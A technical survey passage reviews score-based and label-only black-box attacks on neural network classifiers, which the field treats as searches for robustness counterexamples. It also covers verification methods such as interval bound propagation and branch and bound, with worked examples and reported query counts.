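Much of the research concerns attacks on image classifiers, that is, searches for counterexamples to local robustness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches when only the scores are visible. Other methods keep a population of points, or a record of every query. (An attack by Croce, Rauber and Hein also goes by the name "gradient-free", but it needs the network's weights.)

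### Keeping whatever raises the score

The simplest of these searches stores a single point, changes it at random, queries the network once and keeps the change if the score rises. Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019) analyse a version that compares the current point with two others, at a distance α in a random direction and its opposite. The best of the three becomes the new current point.

On a smooth score with n inputs, the guaranteed gain from a step in a random direction averages 1/n of that from a gradient step. Suppose the gradient g changes by at most C times the distance moved. A step of the right length straight uphill then raises the score by at least |g|²/(2C), and a step of the right length along a random unit vector u raises it by at least (g·u)²/(2C). The average of (g·u)² over all directions is |g|²/n, which gives the factor of 1/n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input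 values, so about 3,072 random steps are needed to match one gradient step.

*Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, does much better than this on images, because it proposes changes to which image classifiers are unusually sensitive:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image. Within each column, every colour value goes up or down by the full ε, with the sign chosen at random for each column and colour.
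2. Pick a square patch at a random position. Set each colour throughout the patch to its original value plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
3. Query the network once. Keep the patch if the score rises, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, shrinking the squares as the search goes on.

The search keeps every pixel value at one end of its allowed range, apart from the cut-off at 0 and 1. If the score were linear in the pixels, its maximum would lie at one of these corners of the box, and linearity is a fair approximation near a typical image. But the search never tests the inside of the box, so it cannot find a violation that exists only there.

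Square Attack tries to maximize the network's output for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its output for the right class, which is the score s(x) for local robustness. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports that this score steers the search towards the nearest decision boundary, and that the search drifts when cross-entropy loss is used instead.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) lists Square Attack's results on three ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.05. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of images, with median query counts of 24, 11 and 1. The median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled the third classifier on at least half the images. Square Attack dates from 2019, but *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still calls it very powerful. *Superpixel Attack* (2025), which presents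 a newer attack of the same kind, notes that Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks.

The convergence proof for Square Attack covers a modified version on smooth functions, and it guarantees only a critical point, where the gradient is zero. In *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, Bouchet and Vidal (2025) use covering direct search, which has a stronger guarantee. It also keeps improvements, but it chooses trial points that, in the long run, leave no gaps around the best point found. Under mild conditions it converges to a local solution, even if the network is continuous but not smooth. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the number of queries. For speed, they alternate these steps with ordinary attack steps, which proved unreliable on their own.

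### Estimating the gradient from queries

A search can also use its queries to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the function increases fastest. The forward-difference method, which changes one input at a time, takes 3,073 queries per gradient for the 3,072-value image. Someone who has the weights needs far less computation. Nesterov (2011) notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that computing all the derivatives of a function takes at most about four times as much work as computing its value.

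SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, moves all the inputs at once. It draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and estimates the gradient as

g = v · (s(x + δv) − s(x − δv)) / (2δ).

Each estimate takes two queries, however many inputs there are. For example, s = 3x₁ + x₂ has gradient (3, 1). With v = (1, 1), the difference quotient along v is 4, and multiplying it by v gives the estimate (4, 4). With v = (1, −1), the quotient is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is exactly (3, 1). With thousands of inputs, averaging over a handful of directions leaves a lot of noise.

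Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw the direction from a normal distribution instead. Averaged over all such directions, the estimate is the gradient of a smoothed score, which at each point is the average score under a normal distribution centred there with standard deviation σ. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), by Ilyas and colleagues, introduced NES as an attack, using the estimate in place of the true gradient in a PGD step. Measuring the score on both sides of the current point takes 2Q queries for Q directions. In *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019), Zhao, Liu and colleagues measure it on one side only and reuse the score at the current point, which takes Q + 1 queries. They chose 20 directions, or 21 queries per estimate.

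Such rough estimates can be enough for an attack to succeed. Roith and colleagues used NES with 50 samples per step to push small colour images into a chosen wrong class. The attack always succeeded and took 1,822 queries on average, fewer than a single forward-difference gradient would need. With 50 random directions among 3,072 dimensions, the estimate points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient, where 90 degrees would mean no information. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve, a signed step based on this estimate makes about 13% as much progress as a PGD step. The 36 or so steps in an average run therefore make about as much progress as four or five PGD steps, which is often enough to fool an undefended classifier.

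Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, proved a general bound on the price of working without gradients. Random-direction methods usually need at most n times as many steps as the corresponding gradient methods. The theorem concerns minimizing a convex function, one that curves upward everywhere, so for a search that maximizes the score the score must be concave. Nesterov's earlier version gives these rates for the gap to the best value after k steps:

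| What the method can assume or measure | Gap with gradients | Gap without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient changes smoothly | 1/k | n/k |
| The same, with an accelerated method | 1/k² | n²/k² |
| Function is only Lipschitz, exact slope along each random direction | 1/√k | √(n/k) |
| Function is only Lipschitz, slope estimated from two queries | 1/√k | n/√k |

In the last row, reaching the same gap takes n² times as many steps, which is over nine million times as many for the small colour image. ReLU scores are neither smooth nor concave, because they have kinks and many local maxima. For such functions, the theory guarantees at most that the search reaches a point with a small gradient. Roith and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised NES that averages infinitely many samples of a smooth score, but leave the case of finitely many samples open. A search that starts in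 a flat region satisfies this guarantee immediately, because the gradient there is already zero.

*NATTACK* (2019) reports that the performance of NES varies from network to network, and gives non-smooth networks with unstable estimates as the probable reason.

### Populations and rankings

A population method keeps many points and uses their scores to decide where to put the next batch. CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, describes the batch by a normal distribution with a centre, an overall width and a shape. In each round it does the following:

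1. Draw a batch of points from the distribution and query each one.
2. Sort the points by score and keep the better half.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the kept points, with the most weight on the best.
4. Stretch the shape along directions in which the kept points moved, and widen the distribution if recent moves of the centre all pointed the same way.

The usual batch size for n inputs is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down. This gives 8 queries per round for the five ACAS Xu inputs and 28 for 3,072 inputs. The shape is an n by n matrix, which has over nine million entries for 3,072 inputs, so large problems often use a diagonal version that stores one width per input.

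Only step 2 uses the scores, and it uses only their order. If the scores are −3, −1 and −0.2, replacing each score s with eˢ or 1,000s preserves their order, so CMA-ES makes the same moves. By contrast, multiplying the scores by 1,000 makes an unsigned NES step 1,000 times longer. A method that uses only ranks therefore needs no tuning to the units of the score, and an enormous score has no more effect than any other score of the same rank. However, such a method can't distinguish a large improvement from a tiny one.

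This insensitivity applies to the final score but not to the values combined to produce it. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, ran CMA-ES on a simulated car transmission that can violate a requirement on engine speed. Of 50 runs from random starts, 12 found a violation within 2,500 simulations. When a second requirement, on the car's speed, was added with "and", the same counterexample still worked, but no run found a violation.

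Differences in scale can cause this. Suppose an input is 20 miles per hour short of violating the speed requirement and 1,000 revolutions per minute short of violating the engine requirement. The combined score is the larger of −20 and −1,000, which is −20. If the search then finds an input that halves the engine shortfall to 500 but leaves the speed shortfall unchanged, the score stays at −20 and the two inputs rank equally.

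Particle swarm optimization also works by comparing scores. Each particle has a position x and a velocity w, and remembers p, the best place it has visited, while the whole swarm shares the best place so far, q. A particle updates its velocity to

w ← c₀w + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(q − x),

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are constants and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers, and then moves by w. This costs one query per particle per round. Researchers used particle swarms to attack classifiers even before NES, and SobolBox used one in the 2026 competition. The basic method has no guarantee of reaching even a local maximum. If all the particles come to rest at the same point, all three terms are zero and they stay there, whatever the slope.

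For some evolution strategies there are proofs of global convergence, and Roith and colleagues study a related method whose theory is further along. In consensus-based optimization, every particle drifts towards an average of all the positions, weighted heavily in favour of high scores, with random noise that grows with its distance from that average. The convergence proofs mostly treat the limit of infinitely many particles. The results on classifiers are mixed:

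| Method | Small colour images, chosen wrong class | ImageNet, any wrong class | ImageNet, chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,786 (0% failed) | 1,072 (1.6%) | 7,651 (1.7%) |
| CMA-ES | 645 (0%) | 259 (0.8%) | 4,692 (0.0%) |
| Consensus-based | 310 (0%) | 120 (1.5%) | 7,800 (3.5%) |

The figures are median queries in successful runs, with failure rates in brackets. The ImageNet columns are for one classifier, Inception-v3, with perturbations at reduced resolution. The CMA-ES figures in those columns come from an older study, and its figure for the small images is for the diagonal version. The consensus method is fastest on the easier problems but fails most often on the hardest one.

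### FFN on the ACAS Xu networks

Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, built a tool for quantified properties, FFN, around a ranking-based search called RACOS (randomized coordinate shrinking). It starts with the whole input box and makes it smaller:

1. Draw 30 points per input uniformly from the current box, which makes 150 for ACAS Xu. Check each against the property and stop at the first violation.
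2. Sort the points by one output of the network. Call the best few positive and the rest negative.
3. Pick one input and one positive point at random. For each negative point, move a limit of that input's range to a random value between the two points, so as to cut the negative point off.
4. Repeat with the smaller box, carrying the best point along. If every side has shrunk to a millionth, start again with a new random seed, until 60 seconds are up.

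In a small example by Das and Mohalik, an output must stay below 15 for x₁ from 4 to 6 and x₂ from 1 to 5. The samples (4, 2), (5, 4) and (6, 4) give outputs of 8, 13 and 14, and the last sample is the positive one. FFN picks x₁ and raises its lower limit to 5 and then to 6, leaving only x₂ to vary. The next sample, (6, 5), gives 16, which violates the property.

For property 2, FFN sorts the points by the clear-of-conflict output, so like SobolBox it searches for extremes of an output rather than of the score. The check in step 1 still uses the full property, so every reported violation is real.

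Das and Mohalik ran FFN on all 45 networks and ten properties. One pass over the 450 combinations took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor with 8 GB of memory. They then repeated each search 100 times and listed the 43 combinations on which more than 90 of the runs found a violation. These examples show the spread:

| Property | Network | Successful runs out of 100 | Samples | Seconds |
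|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1_7, 1_8, 1_9 | 100 | 1 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | 3_9 | 100 | 35 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5_1 | 100 | 170 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4_1 | 100 | 986 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2_9 | 100 | 22,643 | 5 |
| 2 | 1_6 | 96 | 69,740 | 19 |

Where one sample is enough, violations must fill nearly the whole box, and any search would succeed. On property 2, the median over the 36 listed networks is 148 samples, and 19 of the 36 needed fewer than 150. FFN's first 150 samples are plain random sampling from the whole box, so on about half of these networks it usually found the violation before any shrinking. Das and Mohalik compare FFN with two verifiers, and it is faster on most of the list, but they do not compare it with uniform sampling. It is therefore unclear how much the shrinking contributes, even on the five combinations that took more than 10,000 samples.

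The list also shows that both disputed BoxRL-NNV answers were wrong. Its output was "holds" for property 2 on networks 4_1 and 5_1, but FFN found violations on both networks in all 100 of its runs.

The study reports violations of property 2 in 43 of the 45 networks, but this cannot be right because MathWorks proved the property on four of them, leaving at most 41. The 43 may instead be the total number of entries in the list, of which 36 are for property 2.

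Two gaps in the list show that FFN can miss violations. FFN found a violation of property 7 on network 1_9, but the list omits that combination, so at least ten of the 100 runs must have failed. The list also omits network 5_3 for property 2, although the 2026 competition appears to have confirmed a violation there.

### Using every past query

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores seen so far. The model gives each untested point x a predicted score m(x) and an uncertainty u(x) that grows with the distance from tested points. The method next queries the point where a combination such as m(x) + 2u(x) is highest. That point may have a high predicted score, or it may be far from any tested point.

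Bayesian optimization makes one query per step, but the exact calculation for N past queries takes time proportional to N³. That is about a billion operations for 1,000 queries and a million billion for 100,000. The method suits problems with few queries that each take a lot of computation, such as running a driving simulation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found it competitive with Square Attack only at low query counts.

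The convergence guarantees depend on the model's smoothness assumption fitting the score. When scores are Lipschitz but no smoother, as they are for ReLU networks, the guaranteed bound on the gap to the global maximum shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d), the same rate as the covering radius of a fixed sample of N points in d dimensions.

DIRECT, named after "dividing rectangles", queries the centre of the box, splits the box into thirds and queries the new centres. It then repeatedly splits every rectangle that could be the most promising, meaning that its centre score plus K times its size is the highest for some possible Lipschitz constant K. Large values of K favour large rectangles and small values favour high scores, so the search explores and refines at the same time without knowing the true constant.

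DIRECT splits at least one of the largest rectangles in every round, so every rectangle is eventually split and the centres come arbitrarily close to every point. For any continuous score, the best value found therefore converges to the global maximum. Convergence is very slow in many dimensions, because dividing every side into thirds just once produces 3ᵈ rectangles, which is 243 for ACAS Xu but about 2 × 10¹⁴ for 30 inputs. DIRECT also cannot confirm that it has found the maximum, since proving that no higher score exists still requires a valid Lipschitz constant.

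### When only the label is visible

Some systems return only a label, without scores. For these systems, Zhao and colleagues write the score as a function that takes only the values −1 and 1. This function is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps, so neither small differences nor rankings can guide the search.

Sign-OPT replaces this score with a distance. For each direction θ from the original input x₀, let h(θ) be the distance to the nearest misclassified input in that direction. Unlike the label, h usually changes gradually. Bisection can measure it by testing the point halfway between a correctly classified input and a misclassified one, keeping the half that contains the change of label, and repeating. The search looks for a direction in which h is small.

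Measuring the boundary distance h for every trial direction would take many queries. Sign-OPT instead uses one query to check whether the boundary is closer or farther in a slightly different direction. Suppose x₀ is (0, 0) and every input with x₁ above 1 gets the wrong label. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), the boundary is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 away. Going the same distance in the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives x₁ ≈ 1.33, which is past the boundary, so the boundary is closer in the new direction. Each check is recorded as +1 for farther or −1 for closer and multiplied by the change of direction. Averaging many of these products gives an estimated gradient of h, much as in SPSA. Convergence results for this kind of method assume that h is smooth, and they show convergence to a point where its gradient is small, not necessarily to the smallest distance.

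Sign-OPT must start from a misclassified input, which is easy to find if it can be far from the original input. For the handwritten seven, a picture of a three works. The search then moves the misclassified input closer to the original until it falls inside the ε-box. If the region covers every input the network can receive, the starting input is already a counterexample and no search is needed.

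Attacks that use only the network's labels need thousands of queries, while those that use its scores can succeed with dozens, according to *Random Logit Scaling*. *Opportunistic Target Selection* names SurFree and CGBA as examples of label-only methods newer than Sign-OPT.

### Escaping the flat part of the bump example

In the flat region of the bump example, where PGD cannot move, an estimated gradient is also zero if its test steps are small. If the bump is centred at (0.5, 0.5) and SPSA starts at (0.8, 0.7) with δ = 0.01, every query returns −0.5 and every difference is zero, so averaging more directions does not help.

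With δ = 0.2, the pair of queries for v = (1, 1) goes to (1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.5). The second point lies on the slope and scores 0. The estimate is (−0.5 − 0)/0.4 = −1.25 for both inputs, so the search moves down and to the left, towards the bump. In 32% of the square, at least one choice of v gives a useful estimate, compared with less than 10% when δ is 0.01. But at an input on the slope, such as (0.65, 0.5), the larger step makes all the queries miss the bump and land on the plain, so the search doesn't move, whereas a small step would have revealed the uphill direction.

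The other methods differ mainly in how far from home they look:

| Method | What happens on the plain |
|---|---|
| Keeping improvements, small changes | Tests the surroundings of its starting point for ever |
| Keeping improvements, changes of any size | Equals uniform sampling at first; 98% chance of a violation with 200 queries |
| Square Attack | Tests only the four corners of the square and never finds the bump |
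| CMA-ES | All points tie, so success depends on how widely the first batches spread |
| Particle swarm, 20 particles | 81% chance that one of them starts on the slope and draws in the rest |
| Bayesian optimization | Fills the largest gaps until a query hits the slope |
| DIRECT | Refines a grid; a centre lies on the slope by the time the grid is 9 by 9 |
| Label-only search | Has no starting point until a sample happens to be a violation |

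The CMA-ES entry matches what Ernst and Fejlek saw in practice. When their requirement involved the selected gear, which takes only four values, the score was constant over large parts of the input space. CMA-ES then almost always stopped immediately.

DIRECT's grid has 81 points, and no method that uses only scores can guarantee a correct result with fewer queries for every score function with the same Lipschitz constant, which is 10 in the maximum norm. If the square is divided into 81 cells with sides of 1/9, at least one cell has no query in its interior after 80 queries. If every answer so far was −0.5, a pyramid of slope 10 could fill that cell and rise to −0.5 + 10/18, or about 0.06, without changing any of the answers. Using earlier answers to choose later points doesn't help, because the answers are all identical. With five inputs, the same argument gives a minimum of 9⁵ = 59,049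 queries, and with 30 inputs about 4 × 10²⁸.

Searches succeed with far fewer queries in practice because most scores are not flat around a narrow peak, but queries alone cannot rule out that shape for a given score.

### Masked gradients and failed searches

Comparing outputs a finite distance apart can also help when the gradient exists but often points the wrong way. The function x − 0.5 + 0.01 · sin(1000x) rises overall, but the ripple from its sine term makes it slope downward at nearly half of all points. The ripple can change the difference between two values by at most 0.02, so with δ = 0.05 an SPSA estimate of the slope always lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the search climbs steadily. With δ = 0.0001 the estimate follows the ripple's local slope again.

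Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used SPSA to test published defences that had seemed to work, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). An ImageNet classifier protected by a denoising network had 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation, but 0% under SPSA. PixelDefend, a defence for small colour images, dropped from 75% to below 10%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the violations that PGD finds, stayed at about 47%. Uesato and colleagues think the choice of gradient-free method matters little.

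Square Attack also exposed masked gradients. On one defended model, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 2.4%. The advantage is much smaller where gradients are informative. On a digit classifier trained against PGD, with ε = 0.3, PGD left 89.62% correctly classified, and Square Attack left 88.25% after a million queries per image.

The families handle masking differently. Random search, population methods and DIRECT need only scores that differ from point to point, so a wrong or missing derivative does not affect them. They therefore suit networks that round their internal values, provided the search steps are long enough to cross from one flat piece to the next. Bayesian optimization can treat a fine ripple as noise, but its smooth model fits jumps badly.

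None of these methods helps where rounding has made the softmax output constant over a whole region, unless the raw outputs are available. Label-only search still works there because it does not use the scores, but it needs more queries.

Some recent defences deliberately distort the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the network's raw outputs by a random positive factor, which leaves the label unchanged. An input with a true score of −2 and a factor of 0.5 appears as −1, while a better input with a true score of −1 and a factor of 3 appears as −3. A search that compares these distorted scores moves towards the worse input. Positive scores stay positive, so every counterexample remains, and a search can fail because of the defence even when the network is unsafe. Someone verifying their own network can switch the random factor off.

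Uesato and colleagues define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the network's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. A search may fail because the network has no violations or because its obscurity to that search is high, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A second kind of search can reveal obscurity to the first, as the collapsed defences show, but if it also fails, both may have missed the same violation.

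The exception is a region small enough to search completely. Roith and colleagues discuss attacks that change a single pixel of a 224 by 224 image. If each of the pixel's three colour values must go up or down by a fixed amount, there are 8 × 224² = 401,408 possible changes. Trying them all without finding a violation would prove that none exists among them.

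## Search that also proves a bound

A box of real-valued inputs can't be checked one input at a time, as a finite list of single-pixel changes can, so a search must rule out whole sets of inputs at once to produce a proof. One way is to sample inputs and use a Lipschitz constant computed from the weights to bound the output around each sample. Working with the weights directly usually gives a better bound, because the calculation can account for how far each unit's value can move within the box being tested.

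### Four meanings of "certified"

Researchers who work on adversarial attacks use "certified" and "provable" for several different guarantees. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) prove that a counterexample's distance from the original image is within 0.001 of the smallest possible. They start with a counterexample that a gradient attack found at distance d, so the smallest possible distance lies between 0 and d. They then narrow this range by bisection, using Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex. Each check either finds a counterexample, which lowers the upper end of the range, or proves that none exists, which raises the lower end. If d is 0.064, seven checks are always enough. The result can be used to evaluate attacks, since it shows how much closer a perfect attack would have come.

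In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) prove that every input in a box is a counterexample. They collect counterexamples with an ordinary attack, fit a box around them and try to prove that the network gives the same wrong label everywhere inside. If the proof fails, it still produces a linear lower bound on how far that label's score exceeds the others. They then shrink the box to remove inputs where this bound is lowest, keeping the sides as wide as possible, and try again. On a classifier of small colour images, this took about two minutes and gave a box containing about 10⁵⁷³ images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so an average of just over one and a half options per value is enough to reach that number. Such a box is useful to an attacker whose image may change slightly before it reaches the classifier. It also shows a developer that the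 violation is not limited to an isolated point.

A third guarantee is a minimum success rate. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) look for a probability distribution whose random draws fool the classifier with probability at least p. The attacker chooses p in advance. They estimate the probability by querying the network on random draws, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee suits an attacker who can't try out the final image on the target, for example because the defender records every query.

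A sound and complete verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists, which is what people need when deciding whether a network is safe to use. A box full of counterexamples or an attack with a proven success rate can only show that a network is unsafe. The method of Carlini and colleagues does yield a safety proof, because its last check that finds no counterexample shows that the network is robust up to the distance checked. But that proof comes from the complete verifier that runs the check.

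### Searching one linear region at a time

If we fix which ReLUs are "on" (passing their input through) and which are "off" (outputting zero), the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, so a ReLU network is linear on each of many such regions.

The bump network has five units, which could form 32 patterns, but only eight occur. The lines x₁ = a and x₂ = b cut the square into four quarters, and the edge of the pyramid cuts each quarter in two. For instance, the output is 1 − 5(x₁ − a) − 5(x₂ − b) on the upper right face of the pyramid, and 0 outside the pyramid.

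Within one region, finding the violation closest to a given input is a convex problem. It asks for the smallest distance subject to linear conditions, and any local minimum of such a problem is also the global minimum for that region. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, build an attack on this fact:

1. Take a training image that the classifier puts in another class. Bisect the line from it to the original image, which gives a violation close to the decision boundary.
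2. Pick a random point near the closest violation so far. In their tests on handwritten digits, half of these points lie within about 1.6% of the current distance, and four in five lie on the side that faces the original.
3. Work out which ReLUs are on at that point. If the search has already seen the pattern, skip it.
4. Find the violation in that region that is closest to the original image.
5. Keep it if it is closer than the best so far, and go back to step 2. Stop after 400 or 500 regions, and repeat from a few other starting images.

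Suppose the bump is centred at (0.5, 0.5), the original input is (0.8, 0.5) and the search starts from the violation (0.45, 0.46), which is 0.35 from the input. In that quarter of the pyramid, the closest violation is the peak itself, 0.3 away. A random point near the peak probably lies on the right-hand side, where the closest violations are next to (0.6, 0.5), 0.2 away. No violation anywhere is closer, but the search can't prove this because it has not visited the other faces.

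The proof in step 4 covers only one region of the input set, and a large network has far too many regions to visit them all. Even within a region, the answer is approximate in practice. An earlier version of the attack called a commercial solver. To handle millions of units, Croce and colleagues replaced the solver with 500 steps of a method that runs on a graphics card and is about a thousand times faster. The method works on the dual problem, a companion problem whose value never exceeds the true minimum. Once that value passes the best distance found so far, the region provably contains nothing closer and the search moves on.

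### What the closest counterexamples showed about standard attacks

Croce and colleagues compared their attack with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method that minimises the distance to the original image plus a penalty for keeping the right label. The most striking results are for a digit classifier trained with PGD to withstand small changes to every pixel. The attacks instead had to stay within a set Euclidean distance of the original image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images that each attack left correctly classified.

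| Allowed distance | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 73.6 |
| 1.5 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 25.8 |
| 2.0 | 53.6 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 | 24.8 | 53.8 | 0.4 |

The share of images that survive an attack is only an upper limit on the share for which the network is robust. At a distance of 1.5, about three quarters of the images survived the two gradient attacks, but the network was robust on at most about one quarter. An earlier study that took the best result of 11 attacks for each image had lowered the limit only to 35%.

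On most other networks the gap was small. For traffic signs, the linear-region attack matched or beat every rival in all 15 settings, but never by more than 4.2 percentage points. On small colour images it was at worst 1.4 points behind the best attack. On a digit classifier trained against PGD with Euclidean distances, PGD did better by up to 5 points. The linear-region attack is also slow, taking 150 hours for 500 colour images, compared with 55 for Carlini–Wagner and 18 for PGD at a single distance. The experiments therefore show that gradient attacks can fail badly on a particular network without any sign of it in their output, but not that they usually fail.

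Carlini and colleagues measured exactly how far an attack's result was from the true minimum distance, though only on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel. The verifier finished 38 of the 90 cases, and in these the Carlini–Wagner attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. In some cases the closest violation was 30 or 40% closer than the one the attack found, and the gradient had at first led away from it. A small step in the right direction was enough to correct this, but random steps didn't help much.

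The same method can test a defence against all attacks, including future ones. Adversarial training on violations found by PGD raised the average distance to the closest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165 in the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both the ordinary and the trained network. In seven of those cases, however, the distance fell.

### Interval bound propagation

Bound propagation deals with a box of inputs in one pass. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the forward pass by a range:

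1. Start with the range from lᵢ to uᵢ of each input.
2. For each unit in the next layer, compute the lowest possible sum. Multiply each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end, add the products and add the bias. For the highest possible sum, swap the ends.
3. Apply the ReLU to both ends.
4. Repeat up to the last layer. The upper end of the score's range is a proven upper bound.

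This takes roughly as much work as two ordinary forward passes, which is cheap enough for certified training.

In the safe version of the bump, with peak 0.25, the last unit computes ReLU(0.25 − 1.25S), where S is the sum of the four first-layer outputs. If the bump is centred at (0.5, 0.5), each first-layer unit has an input between −0.5 and 0.5 and an output between 0 and 0.5. S therefore lies between 0 and 2, the last ReLU's input lies between −2.25 and 0.25, and its output lies between 0 and 0.25. The score is at most −0.25, so a single pass proves the property. This proof works wherever the bump is centred, because S is never negative. The proof from samples needed 25 queries and a Lipschitz constant.

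For the original bump, with peak 1, the same pass gives an output between 0 and 1 and an upper bound of 0.5 on the score, which leaves the property undecided. A tighter bound wouldn't help, since 0.5 is the true maximum. To settle the property, the search has to find an input with a positive score by sampling points or splitting the square.

Interval bounds are rarely this accurate. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wan and colleagues, gives an example with inputs x from 1 to 3 and y from 2 to 4. Two hidden units compute 2x + y and x + 2y, and the output is the second minus the first. The hidden ranges are 4 to 10 and 5 to 11, so interval propagation gives an output between −5 and 7. To reach −5, x and y would have to be at their highest for the first unit and at their lowest for the second. Since both hidden values are always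 positive, the output is y − x, which lies between −1 and 3.

Suppose the output must stay at or below 4. It does, but a single interval pass over the whole box can't prove it. Carrying formulas in x and y through the network instead of numbers proves it in one pass. The other remedy is to divide the box. In this example, the interval bound for each piece exceeds the piece's true maximum by the sum of its two widths. Cutting both ranges into quarters makes each width 0.5 and lowers the overall bound from 7 to 4, but takes 16 passes.

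Formulas become inexact at a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, because its output is then not a linear function of the input. Most current verifiers enclose the output between two straight lines. For an input z between −2 and 4, the output is at least z and at most (2/3)(z + 2). At z = 0 the upper line gives 4/3, while the true output is 0. Errors like this accumulate over the layers, but a ReLU whose input has a known sign adds none.

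### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines a bounding method with repeated splitting:

1. Put the whole region on a list.
2. Take a piece off the list and compute an upper bound on its score. If the bound is zero or less, discard the piece.
3. Otherwise, run the network at one point of the piece, such as its midpoint. If the score is positive, stop and return this counterexample.
4. If not, split the piece in two and add both halves to the list.
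5. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds.

The table shows the algorithm on the unsafe bump, centred at (0.3, 0.75), with interval bounds.

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Upper bound on score | Score at midpoint | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Split x₁ |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | not needed | Discard |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Split x₂ |
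| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 | not needed | Discard |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Return (0.25, 0.75) |

Two bounds eliminate three quarters of the square, and the third midpoint is a violation. The bump's position helps here, but the search is short for any centre if it always splits the piece with the highest bound and breaks ties by choosing the smaller piece. After eight splits, the piece containing the centre has sides of 1/16, and its midpoint is close enough to the peak to be a violation. The search therefore needs at most 17 pieces, whereas a method that uses only scores needs 81 queries for a guarantee. Even on the flat plain, the bounds show which half can contain the bump.

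Splitting the input box is practical for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but halving every side of the box once for a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Verifiers for images therefore usually split on a ReLU. One piece contains the inputs for which the value entering that unit is positive or zero, and the other contains the rest. The unit is linear on each piece, so its relaxation error disappears.

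When every ReLU has a fixed sign on a piece, the piece is a single linear region, and a linear program finds the exact maximum there. With exact arithmetic, the algorithm therefore finishes with the right answer after finitely many splits. Branch and bound can discard billions of linear regions with a single bound, whereas the attack by Croce and colleagues visits them one by one.

The relaxation also improves step 3. It identifies the input at which the relaxed network appears to violate the requirement most, or comes closest to violating it. Running the real network on that input shows whether an apparent violation is real or results from the loose bound.

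### Which piece to examine first

Branch and bound can stop at the first counterexample, so if the property is false, checking the pieces most likely to contain one first can save time. If the property holds, the search has to rule out counterexamples in every piece, and the order makes little difference. The order affects neither soundness nor completeness.

Eager falsification, from 2021, applies this idea to the wrong labels. Guo and colleagues split a robustness property into one problem per wrong label and use bound propagation to get a range for every output. They then rank each wrong label by its highest possible output minus the right label's lowest possible output. In one example, the right label's range is 1 to 14 and the wrong labels have ranges of 4 to 24, −11 to 0 and −4 to 8. The first wrong label scores 24 − 1 = 23 and is checked first, and the third scores 7. The second label's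 output can never exceed the right label's, so it needs no further check.

The largest reported speed-up, 218 times, comes from a test with DeepZ, a fast but incomplete verifier. All 100 images in that test were robust, so the speed-up has little to do with finding counterexamples early. The ranking step excluded every wrong label in about 11 seconds, while DeepZ alone took 2,362 seconds. The verifier Neurify already excludes impossible labels, so its speed-up of at most 4.55 times comes from the order alone. For large perturbations, the benefit disappeared with most of the verifiers.

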